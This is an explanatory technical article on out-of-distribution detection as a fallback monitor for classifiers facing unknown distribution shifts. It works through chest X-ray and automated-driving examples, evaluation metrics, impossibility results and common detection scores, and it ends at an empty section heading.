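# Out-of-distribution detection as a fallback monitor when the kinds of deployment shift are unknown

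## Distribution shift and what a monitor can observe

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system is in use, inputs that differ from its training data. It is needed because classifiers return one of their known answers for every input, even when none fits. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and labels it as a dish. A detector would let the system reject the picture or hand it to a person. Their survey dates the term to 2017 and covers the many methods proposed since.

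Most of these methods compute a dissimilarity score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Such a monitor is heuristic. Its developers do not need to specify beforehand what will change, but they have no guarantee that it will catch any particular change. Whether its alarms coincide with the system's mistakes depends on what differs between training and deployment.

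### How a new hospital can differ from the old one

Take a classifier that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia and moves to a new hospital. Let X stand for the film and Y for the correct reading. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency with which each kind of film occurs together with each reading, and it splits in two ways, as DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking data, sets out:

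P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(X) is the distribution of incoming films, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each reading given the film. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) in training and in deployment.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested neural networks on films from hospitals other than the ones they were trained on. They used 158,323 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each neural network by the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia film above a random film without pneumonia, so 0.5 is chance. A network trained on Mount Sinai films scored 0.802 on new films from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on films from NIH. A network trained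 on NIH films scored 0.750 on new NIH films and 0.695 on Mount Sinai films. Several different changes could produce drops of this size.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The new hospital uses a different scanner, which changes the contrast of its films but not their correct readings. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, simulated this on chest films by varying the proportion from each of two scanners. They also varied the proportion of women, which they count as covariate shift too.

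Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes more or less common but looks the same on films. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as frequent on pneumonia films as on others. By Bayes' rule, a film with that shadow has an 84% chance of being pneumonia at Mount Sinai and an 11% chance at NIH. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports results from four centres where the frequency of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) ranged from 1.7% to 27.6%. The proportion of the product's positive calls that were correct ranged from 5% to 100%. The study treats these comparisons as exploratory, since one centre had only five cases, and the product's error rates also varied between centres.

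Definitions of label shift vary. Most writers hold P(X | Y) fixed, but Roschewitz and colleagues hold P(Y | X) fixed. When prevalence changes, both can stay fixed only if the image X fully determines the diagnosis Y.

**Semantic shift** occurs when inputs belong to none of the classes or situations in the training data. For example, if a clerk sends a knee X-ray to the chest classifier, it still outputs "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", though neither label applies to a knee.

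**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of correct outputs for a given input. For example, the new hospital may apply a stricter definition of pneumonia. Even research datasets differ in how their labels were assigned. Human curators labelled the Indiana films from the radiologists' reports, while language-processing software extracted the labels for the NIH and Mount Sinai films, so a borderline film could receive a different label depending on where it was taken. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared models across several X-ray datasets in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* and concluded that the generalisation problem came from a shift in the labels, not the images.

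Real moves mix these types of shift, and the mixture can mislead the classifier. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital system from the film for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, sorting the pooled films by hospital gave a ranking score of 0.861. A network trained on films from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new films from those hospitals and 0.815 on films from Indiana. To test the explanation, they built training sets in which only the prevalence of pneumonia at the two hospitals differed. A tenfold difference raised the score on films from those hospitals but not on films from Indiana. Part of the network's apparent skill at finding pneumonia probably came from recognising the hospital.

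### Several meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the training distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this definition as a source of confusion, because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. Farquhar and Gal distinguish four types, which they call transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and offer a template for stating which shifts a piece of research covers.

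The surveys support this complaint. According to Yang and colleagues, mainstream OOD detection looks for semantic shift, especially new classes, because a good classifier should handle covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detection method, likewise counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution (ID). Under this definition, the knee film is OOD but a film from an unfamiliar scanner is ID. Yang and colleagues also give another definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They mention medical imaging as a field where developers may want to reject any input that differs from the training data, including images from new scanners.

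"Semantic shift" is also used inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in P(Y | X), which other work calls concept shift, and illustrates it with new classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it to mean a change in a hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism that the inputs may not plainly reveal.

The broad sense of OOD suits a monitor for unknown kinds of shift, since a narrower sense would already specify the kind. However, the broad label explains little about a shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by acting in an environment, where calling a test OOD does not determine which part of the environment changed. A developer who reads that a detector works well on OOD data therefore has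 to check which OOD data was used, because a good result on unseen classes is poor evidence that the detector will work on data from a new scanner.

### What reaches the monitor

In deployment, a monitor can observe the input (here the film), the network's activations, which are the numbers its intermediate layers compute, and the output, usually a probability for each class. It rarely has the correct answer, which in a hospital may come days later from a further examination, or never.

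A monitor that sees only the films and the classifier's activations and outputs cannot detect a pure concept shift until someone supplies correct labels. If the hospital tightens its definition of pneumonia and the same kinds of film keep arriving, some of the classifier's answers become wrong. But the distribution of films doesn't change, and neither do the distributions of activations and outputs, because both are functions of the film.

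A detectable shift may show up in a model's inputs, activations or outputs, but not in all three. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool a network. Their pixels are almost identical to those of normal images, but they produce drastically different activations. By contrast, a few black pixels are an obvious defect in an image but barely change the activations or the output. Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing a classifier's outputs on chest X-rays detected changes in prevalence well but caught fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women. Checking the classifier's confidence also misses inputs on which it is certain but wrong, according to DataEval.

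It also matters whether the monitor tests one input or many. Jaziri and colleagues describe OOD detection as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the film came from the training distribution, and the monitor rejects it when the score crosses the threshold. A batch test checks whether hundreds of films, taken together, could have come from that distribution. The two tests can disagree. If a classifier moves from NIH to Mount Sinai, each pneumonia film may look ordinary, and the shift is visible only in the batch, where about 34 films in a hundred show pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred at NIH. A single knee film among a thousand chest films is easy to spot on its own but barely changes the batch average. A hospital can use a single-input result to withhold one reading, whereas a batch result comes too late for that but can show that the classifier needs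 attention.

Condensing an input into one score also loses information. Jaziri and colleagues applied several detectors to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The scores separated the ordinary photographs from the OOD images, but they overlapped heavily between different kinds of OOD image, so one could not tell from a high score whether a picture was corrupted or showed something new. Extending earlier work, they also prove that, outside degenerate cases, any monitor that uses a single score has some shifts it cannot detect. Many different inputs share the same score, so if deployment makes some of them more common and others rarer without changing the total at each score, the distribution of scores stays the same and the monitor raises alarms at its usual rate. The proof does not show how often such a shift would arise in practice.

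### Familiar inputs and correct outputs

A developer mostly wants warning of wrong answers, and the monitor measures unfamiliarity. Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Normal operation, no alarm | Familiar-looking error: no alarm, though one was needed |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Benign novelty: an alarm that nobody needed | A failure that the alarm catches |

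Benign novelty is an input unlike the training data that the system still handles correctly. The Indiana films may be an example. Films differ so clearly between hospitals that a sensitive monitor could flag most films from a new one. Yet the Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.756 in Indiana, and Zech and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from its 0.802 at Mount Sinai. The evidence is thin, because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia films and the confidence interval ran from 0.674 to 0.838, but a monitor that stopped every Indiana film would have discarded many correct readings.

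A model can make errors on familiar-looking inputs without any distribution shift. The NIH network scored 0.750 on films from its own hospital, so it ranked the wrong film first in a quarter of all pairs even though none of the inputs were OOD.

Two kinds of uncertainty help explain why a model errs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data would reduce it. For example, a network that has seen few X-rays of children would be less uncertain in this way if it were trained on more of them. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with the right model, because the input doesn't fully determine the output. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray could be either infection or fluid.

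### Measuring a monitor on ten films

Suppose a monitor scores ten films, five from the old hospital (ID) and five from the new one (OOD), and the scores run from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least familiar.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | old | old | old | new | old | new | old | new | new | new |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as less familiar than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In the film example, five new films and five old ones make 25 pairs. The new film with score 4 ranks as less familiar than three of the old films, the one with score 6 ranks as less familiar than four, and the remaining three rank as less familiar than all five. That makes 22 correctly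 ordered pairs out of 25, for an AUROC of 0.88.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five old films, that means accepting all of them, so the threshold lies just above 7. The monitor then also accepts the new films with scores 4 and 6, so FPR@95 is 40%. FPR stands for false positive rate, but Yang and colleagues follow the convention that treats ID as the positive class, so a "false positive" here is a missed OOD input rather than a false alarm, its usual meaning when people discuss alarms.

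Recall at a fixed false positive rate uses that ordinary sense and is closer to how a hospital would run the monitor. The false positive rate is now the share of harmless ID inputs that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag. If all five old films are harmless and the hospital tolerates a rate of 20%, or one false alarm among the five, the monitor can flag every score above 5. It then catches four of the five new films, a recall of 80%. If the hospital tolerates no false alarms, recall drops to 60%. AUROC stays at 0.88 because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that no hospital would choose.

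All of these figures measure how well the monitor catches films from the new hospital. Suppose instead that the aim is to catch misreadings, and that the classifier misread the films with scores 2, 4, 8 and 10. With the same scores and the threshold still above 5, the monitor catches two of the four errors, and three of its five alarms are for films that the classifier read correctly. The probability that a misread film scores higher than a correctly read one is 14 in 24, or 0.58, barely above chance. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) likewise reports, from experiments on popular datasets, that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety and that ranking monitors by those results does not identify the one that best detects errors.

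## Deciding whether the coming shifts can be named

A developer who expects fog can collect foggy images and train a detector to recognise them. This detector is a targeted monitor, built for a single named kind of change or uncertainty. Supporters of heuristic monitors recommend them as a fallback for changes that nobody could name in advance.

### The argument for a fallback

The case rests on four premises:

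1. Building a targeted monitor requires some knowledge of what will change.
2. The developers of some systems cannot get that knowledge before deployment.
3. A silent failure costs more than a moderate number of false alarms.
4. Failures fall on unfamiliar inputs often enough for a test of unfamiliarity to catch a useful share of them.

If these hold, a general test of unfamiliarity is better than no test where no targeted monitor is available, but that is no reason to prefer it to a targeted monitor.

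Research on autonomous systems supports the claim that developers may not know which shifts are coming. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) object that existing detectors often need access to a network's internals, or exposure during training to the types of shift that developers anticipate. They consider this a critical limitation when a car meets something unforeseen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that the deployment environment may be underspecified or even unknown at design time, and that faults, cyberattacks and new user needs change a system's behaviour during its lifetime.

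Supporters of the two main targeted alternatives can dispute how much a developer must know about the coming shift to use them. A developer can test for covariate shift without knowing whether the change will be fog or a new camera, and a measure of epistemic uncertainty requires no description of the shift at all. Developers can also often name more shifts than they suppose. Keser and colleagues used datasets of fog, hazards lying in the road and synthetic objects added to street scenes, all of which an engineer could have listed in advance.

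Whether false alarms are worth their cost depends on how good the monitor is. Suppose a share π of inputs would lead to failure, each silent failure costs C, and each alarm costs c because a person has to look at the input and, if necessary, prevent the failure. A monitor with recall r that flags a share f of harmless inputs pays for itself if

π r C > [π r + (1 − π) f] c

Suppose one input in a thousand leads to failure (π = 0.001) and a failure costs 100 times as much as an alarm (C = 100c). A monitor with a recall r of 60% and a false positive rate f of 1% then saves 0.06c per input and costs about 0.011c, so it is worth having even though it misses 40% of the failures. For a monitor no better than chance, r equals f and the condition becomes πC > c. Such a monitor is worth having only if sending every input to a person would also be worthwhile, which it isn't in this example because πC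 is only 0.1c.

Most critics therefore dispute the link between unfamiliarity and failure. Examples include *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and the more recent *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Jaziri and colleagues accept that detectors raise alarms but doubt that an alarm is enough, because the right response depends on the kind of shift. An operator may need to remove noise from one input, discard another and retrain the model on a third. The main theoretical objection, which is more basic, is that no test of unfamiliarity can be general.

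### Why no score works against every shift

Let P be the training distribution of inputs and Q the distribution after the shift, with densities p(x) and q(x). A developer who knows both can flag x when the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds some constant k. A lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 shows that no other test with the same or a lower false positive rate has a higher recall.

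The proof is short. Let R* be the set of inputs that this rule flags, and let R be the set that a rival test flags, with P(R) no larger than P(R*). Inputs in R* but not in R have q(x) > k p(x), and inputs in R but not in R* have q(x) ≤ k p(x). Adding up over both groups gives

Q(R*) − Q(R) ≥ k [P(R*) − P(R)] ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the difference in recall, so the rival cannot have higher recall. A targeted monitor can approximate this test because examples or a simulator provide samples from Q. For example, a classifier trained to separate foggy images from ordinary training images in effect estimates the ratio.

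Without Q, a developer cannot compute the ratio, and every substitute misses some shifts. Any monitor that does not flag everything has an acceptance region, the set of inputs that raise no alarm, and Q can lie entirely inside it. For example, if a monitor flags 5% of training inputs, Q could be P restricted to the other 95%. This Q differs from P, but the monitor's recall on it is zero.

That Q does little damage if the correct output for each input stays the same. The system receives only inputs that could have appeared in training, and its error rate can rise by a factor of at most 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%. But if Q instead contains only the draws from P that the monitor accepts and the system gets wrong, every output is wrong and the monitor never raises an alarm. Such a Q exists whenever the system makes some errors inside the acceptance region.

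Changing the threshold doesn't remove the problem. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a single score leaves some shifts undetectable, even if it uses exact knowledge of P. On those shifts, recall equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is 0.5. Jaziri and colleagues later extended this result.

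Their example uses points on a plane. P is a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin, with two independent coordinates of equal spread, and the score is the log density, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. The shift moves each point to the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. For instance, (1, −1) and (1.4, 0.2) both move to (1, 1). A plot of the new points would show a line instead of a round cloud, but the distribution of scores is unchanged. A different test, which flags points lying exactly on the diagonal, would catch all the shifted points with no false alarms, but it would miss almost every other shift.

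Choosing a score therefore means making an implicit guess about Q. One natural rule is to flag inputs that have low density under P. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best test against a Q that spreads inputs evenly over all possible values, because q(x) is then constant and the ratio q(x)/p(x) is largest where p(x) is smallest. Images drawn from such a Q look like static, which is not the change most developers fear. Some researchers make their guess explicit by dividing p(x) by a second density. Zhang and colleagues describe one group that took this density from a model of artificially perturbed training data, another that used a general image compressor, and a third that used a model of a broad collection of images. Which choice works best depends on the shift that occurs.

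Even knowing P exactly does not guarantee the best detector. Zhang and colleagues took a generative model, which assigns a density to every image, and treated its output as the training distribution, so they knew P exactly. For Q they used photographs of celebrities. The true density gave an AUROC of 0.96. A second model, partially trained on 40,000 samples from the first, was a worse estimate of P but gave 0.98, because its errors happened to lower the density of the faces more than that of samples from P.

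### What more training data can achieve

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when collecting more data can overcome these limits. It calls OOD detection learnable for a family of pairs (P, Q) if some algorithm, given only labelled samples from P, approaches the lowest error its class of rules allows for every pair in the family as the number of samples grows. Errors include misclassifying or flagging ID inputs and accepting OOD inputs.

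If the training distribution P and the shifted distribution Q can be any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable with any class of rules that can both accept and flag inputs. This is because P and Q may both produce the same image. The better decision about that image then depends on how often inputs from Q arrive, which can't be estimated from samples from P.

Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when P and Q never produce the same input. For rules based on fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable in the family of all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel takes one of finitely many values, but there are far too many possible images for that to be reassuring. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues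 (2024) extended the impossibility results from error rates to AUROC, so judging detectors by AUROC doesn't avoid them. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful view by adding assumptions. They first relax the definition of learnability to let the number of samples needed vary without limit between distributions. Non-overlap alone is still not enough, because any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. Detection does become learnable if OOD inputs always lie farther than a distance τ from every input that P can produce. A monitor can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples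 fill in the region that P covers. If that region also has a known maximum width, the number of examples that suffices can be calculated in advance, though it may be impractical in a space with many dimensions. Non-overlapping distributions with sufficiently smooth densities are learnable too.

These assumptions about Q could also be wrong, but they require much less knowledge than describing fog would. A developer has to believe only that new situations will look sufficiently different from old ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

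### Whether real shifts look like the worst case

In the impossibility proofs, an imaginary opponent chooses the shifted distribution Q after seeing the detection score. A supporter of the fallback can reply that weather, camera faults and new road users are not chosen to defeat the score, so a blind spot that exists mathematically may never matter on a road.

Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this reply. A standard test pairs CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, with photographs of house numbers. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, however many samples they took. If so, the true density p(x) is zero for every house number, and scoring by that density would separate the two sets perfectly. They call this assumption reasonable but untestable.

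In practice the developer has only an estimate of p(x), and small errors in it can reverse the ranking. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally likely ID inputs and ten thousand OOD inputs. A model that wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the OOD inputs gives each one a probability of one in a million. That is slightly more than each ID input retains, so every OOD input ranks as more familiar than every ID input. The model's average log-likelihood on ID data still falls by only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues think such errors explain why generative models have assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

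The reply is also weaker for shifts that only change the proportions of familiar inputs. A car might recognise pedestrians poorly at dusk even though its training data contain dusk scenes. Moving it to a northern city with long twilights would give it more of the inputs it handles worst, but no unfamiliar ones. Nobody chose that shift to defeat the monitor, yet it resembles the harmful Q constructed above. The reply does not apply when an attacker is trying to get inputs past the monitor, because the attacker chooses Q.

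So the fallback is most plausible for accidental changes that bring in visibly new inputs. Even then, developers need to measure how often its alarms coincide with failures, in language models as well as in camera-based systems.

### What practitioners reported to NIST

Developers will have trouble finding a standard list of shifts and monitors. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) combines the workshop results with a review of 87 papers.

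They describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology as still at an early stage. Participants reported a lack of trusted guidelines and standards, and said it was often unclear what to monitor or what to do once a monitor detects an anomaly. They also wanted performance baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, and they lacked correct labels to check outputs against. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, lists detecting performance degradation and drift among the barriers, and how often to monitor among the open questions.

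According to Rao and colleagues, participants also said that the significant cost of comprehensive monitoring may deter organisations from monitoring. The document collects practitioners' opinions and published concerns, mostly about generative AI, and does not test any method, so it does not show whether heuristic monitors work. But several contributors stressed that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, which suggests that developers will have to decide system by system.

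### Sorting the shifts for an automated car

A developer can decide by listing the foreseeable shifts and checking whether examples or a simulator exist for each. If either exists, the developer builds a targeted monitor for that shift. The heuristic monitor covers the remaining listed shifts and anything the list omits.

Suppose a car's camera system was trained on European street scenes. A good starting point for naming the shifts it may meet is its operational design domain, the description of the system and its environment on which the safety claims depend. For each condition in that description, the developer can ask what would happen if the condition failed. Hodge and colleagues suggest checking several causes, including hardware and software faults, weather beyond the limits anticipated at design time, and gaps in the training data where collection was too dangerous or expensive. For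 the car, this might give the following list.

| Possible change | Available examples | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fog beyond the design limit | Existing datasets of foggy streets | Fog detector |
| Blur from a failing camera | Training images with artificial blur | Sharpness check |
| Chinese traffic signs | Photographs from China | Location check |
| A rare European sign | A few training images | Measure of epistemic uncertainty |
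| Much more driving at dusk | Dusk scenes in the training data | Batch test on the share of dusk scenes |
| Objects lying in the road | Datasets of some objects | Hazard detector for those objects, heuristic monitor for the rest |
| A lower speed limit on unsigned roads | None, because the images look the same | Legal updates, since no image monitor can help |
| Anything not listed | None | Heuristic monitor |

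Targeted monitors detect shifts better, and each one also points to a response. The car can slow down in fog, and a mechanic can replace a failing camera. An alarm from the heuristic monitor shows only that something is unusual, so the car needs a cautious response that suits many causes. Some targeted monitors also need no machine learning. For example, a map position is enough to show that a car designed for Europe is in China.

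Hodge and colleagues use road signs to distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input. A Chinese sign is outside the domain for which the developers made their safety claims. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the model may not have learned it. A heuristic monitor might flag both, even though the car needs to leave automated mode in the first case and the model needs more training images in the second.

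The fallback is most useful when the possible shifts can't all be listed, as with objects in the road. A dataset can include tyres and crates, but not everything that might fall off a lorry. Keser and colleagues built a monitor for this situation. A large pretrained vision model converts each camera image into a list of numbers, which is treated as a point in a space, and a second model estimates how densely the training images occupy each region of that space. The monitor raises an alarm when an image falls in a sparse region. The unstated assumption is that unexpected scenes will land in sparse regions.

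This approach reportedly outperformed existing detectors. Removing the images it flagged also improved the results of a network that labels each part of a street scene, which supports the claimed link between unfamiliarity and failure. However, the tests used shifts that researchers had already thought of, and the threshold was set with a few examples from both inside and outside the training distribution. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about shifts that nobody has imagined.

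The developer should also revise the list after deployment. If the heuristic monitor repeatedly flags a new type of delivery robot, the flagged inputs are examples the developer lacked at design time. The developer can add them to the training data or use them to build a targeted monitor for the robot.

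## Choosing a score for how unfamiliar an input is

Every score assumes a way in which unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones. They might make the classifier less confident, lie far from the training data in the network's internal representation, or have a low probability under a separate model of that data. Most of the scores below are post-hoc, which means a developer can add them to a finished network without retraining it. In every formula, a higher value means a less familiar input, although some papers use the opposite sign.

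### Scores from the classifier's output

For each input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, f₁ to f_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The simplest score uses only the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

s_MSP(x) = 1 − max p_i

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) as a way to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. Its use for out-of-distribution detection relies on a classifier spreading its probability across classes when an input belongs to none of them. They warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence in isolation, so a monitor should use it only to rank inputs.

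Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses computes the logits (4, 0, 0) for one photograph and (10, 6, 6) for another. The second set is the first with 6 added to each logit, so both give "cat" a probability of 0.965, and the two photographs get the same MSP score.

The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the information that softmax discards:

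s_energy(x) = −log [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

For the first photograph the sum is e⁴ + 1 + 1 = 56.6, and its logarithm is 4.04. For the second, the logarithm is 10.04. The energies are therefore −4.04 and −10.04, so the first photograph counts as less familiar.

Larger logits, which give lower energy, can indicate that an input is familiar. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the usual training loss pushes energy down on the training data. Using energy as a score assumes that training doesn't lower it as much on unfamiliar inputs. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a familiar image and a photograph of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

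Since log(max p_i) = max f_i + s_energy(x), MSP is essentially the energy with the largest logit removed. Energy should therefore do better when the size of that logit reflects familiarity, and MSP should do better when it varies for other reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) gives an example of each. When a model with an ordinary output layer learned its classes in five successive batches, energy had an AUC of 0.84 and MSP had 0.79. With twenty batches, energy fell to 0.73 while MSP was 0.80. One possible reason is that logits learned at different times end up on different scales.

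Some developers use the largest logit alone as the score. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the negative energy always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K. The two scores differ by only 0.04 for both photographs above, but they differ more when several classes have similar logits.

ODIN, which also builds on MSP, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. It also nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability, to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The nudge requires access to the network's gradients and a second pass through the network. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *No True State-of-the-Art?* that developers normally tune the constant and the size of the nudge on OOD samples, which somebody preparing for unknown shifts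 does not have.

MSP and energy add almost no computation, because the classifier computes the logits anyway. MSP also works with a commercial product that returns only probabilities, but energy doesn't, because the logits can't be recovered from probabilities. With such a product, a developer could also apply the method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022), which uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. The method fits an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the data at random, to the classifier's outputs on a validation set. An output counts as unusual if the trees can separate it from the rest in a few splits. Diers and Pigorsch report better detection than existing methods on common image datasets, especially where the classifier's accuracy was low.

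### Distances between features

An unfamiliar input can produce a confident output and still look unusual inside the network. Feature distances use the activations of an internal layer, usually the last one before the logits. These activations form a vector h(x), and inputs with similar content tend to have vectors close together. The Mahalanobis score works as follows:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record h(x) for each.
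2. For each class c, average these vectors to get a mean μ_c.
3. Estimate a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much each feature varies around its class mean and how the features vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

s_Maha(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

If a class has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, most training points lie near the diagonal where the features are equal. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, but the Mahalanobis distance divides by the standard deviation in each direction. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal and 0.1 across it, so the Mahalanobis distance is 2.83/√1.9 ≈ 2.1 for (2, 2) and 2.83/√0.1 ≈ 8.9 for (2, −2). The point (2, 2) is an ordinary member of the class,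 while (2, −2) breaks a pattern that nearly all the training data follow.

Using Mahalanobis distance as the score assumes that each class forms a single cloud of points, that all the clouds have the same shape, and that unfamiliar inputs fall outside them. The developer needs labelled training data and access to the internal layer that supplies the features. Estimating the shared covariance matrix Σ takes a lot of data, because with 2,000 features it has about two million distinct entries. A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training data, so that features that vary across the whole dataset count for less.

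Nearest-neighbour (kNN) scores require no assumption about the shape of the classes. The score of an input x is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest stored training vector. With k greater than 1, a single stray training point no longer makes its surroundings look familiar. For example, with training points at 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line, new inputs at 4 and 11 both score 1 when k = 1, but score 2 and 8 when k = 2. This assumes that familiar inputs always have several training examples nearby.

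Storing those examples takes a lot of memory. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 1.2 million training images. With a network that has 2,048 features, their vectors take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the class means and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis need about 25 megabytes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that kNN was among those that could increase the computation needed to process an image by orders of magnitude, whereas MSP added almost none. They also warn that scores relying on stored training representations are open to privacy attacks, which matters if the training data are medical records.

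### Density and reconstruction error

A density score fits a model p to the training data and uses

s_density(x) = −log p(x)

The model can describe the raw input or a feature vector. If it is a single Gaussian over features, this score equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so both rank inputs identically. A Gaussian mixture combines several Gaussians with different centres, shapes and weights, so it can fit training data that fall into separate groups.

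A normalizing flow is more flexible. It learns an invertible function g that stretches and squeezes the space until the training vectors resemble a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density N is easy to compute. The density of a vector v is then

p(v) = N(g(v)) × |det J(v)|

where J(v) is the matrix of derivatives of g at v, and its determinant corrects for the stretching. In one dimension, if the training values have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a suitable g simply halves each value. The density at 2 is then N(1) × ½ = 0.242 × 0.5 = 0.121.

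Reconstruction error requires no probabilities. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder D, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. The score measures how badly this fails:

s_rec(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Using reconstruction error as the score assumes that a network trained to compress familiar inputs will rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly. The two correlated features from the Mahalanobis example show how this can fail. An autoencoder with a code of one number would do best by storing the position along the diagonal. It would rebuild (2, 2) perfectly and turn (2, −2) into (0, 0), a squared error of 8. But it would also rebuild (20, 20) perfectly, even though that point is far from anything in training, with a Mahalanobis distance of about 20.5.

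Density and reconstruction scores need no labels and no access to the classifier, since they come from a separate model trained on the training inputs. The developer has to train that model and run it on every new input. Zhang and colleagues left methods based on generative models out of the OpenOOD comparison. At the time, nobody had shown that these methods could scale to ImageNet, and they were generally less competitive than scores based on a classifier.

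### A density monitor for automated driving

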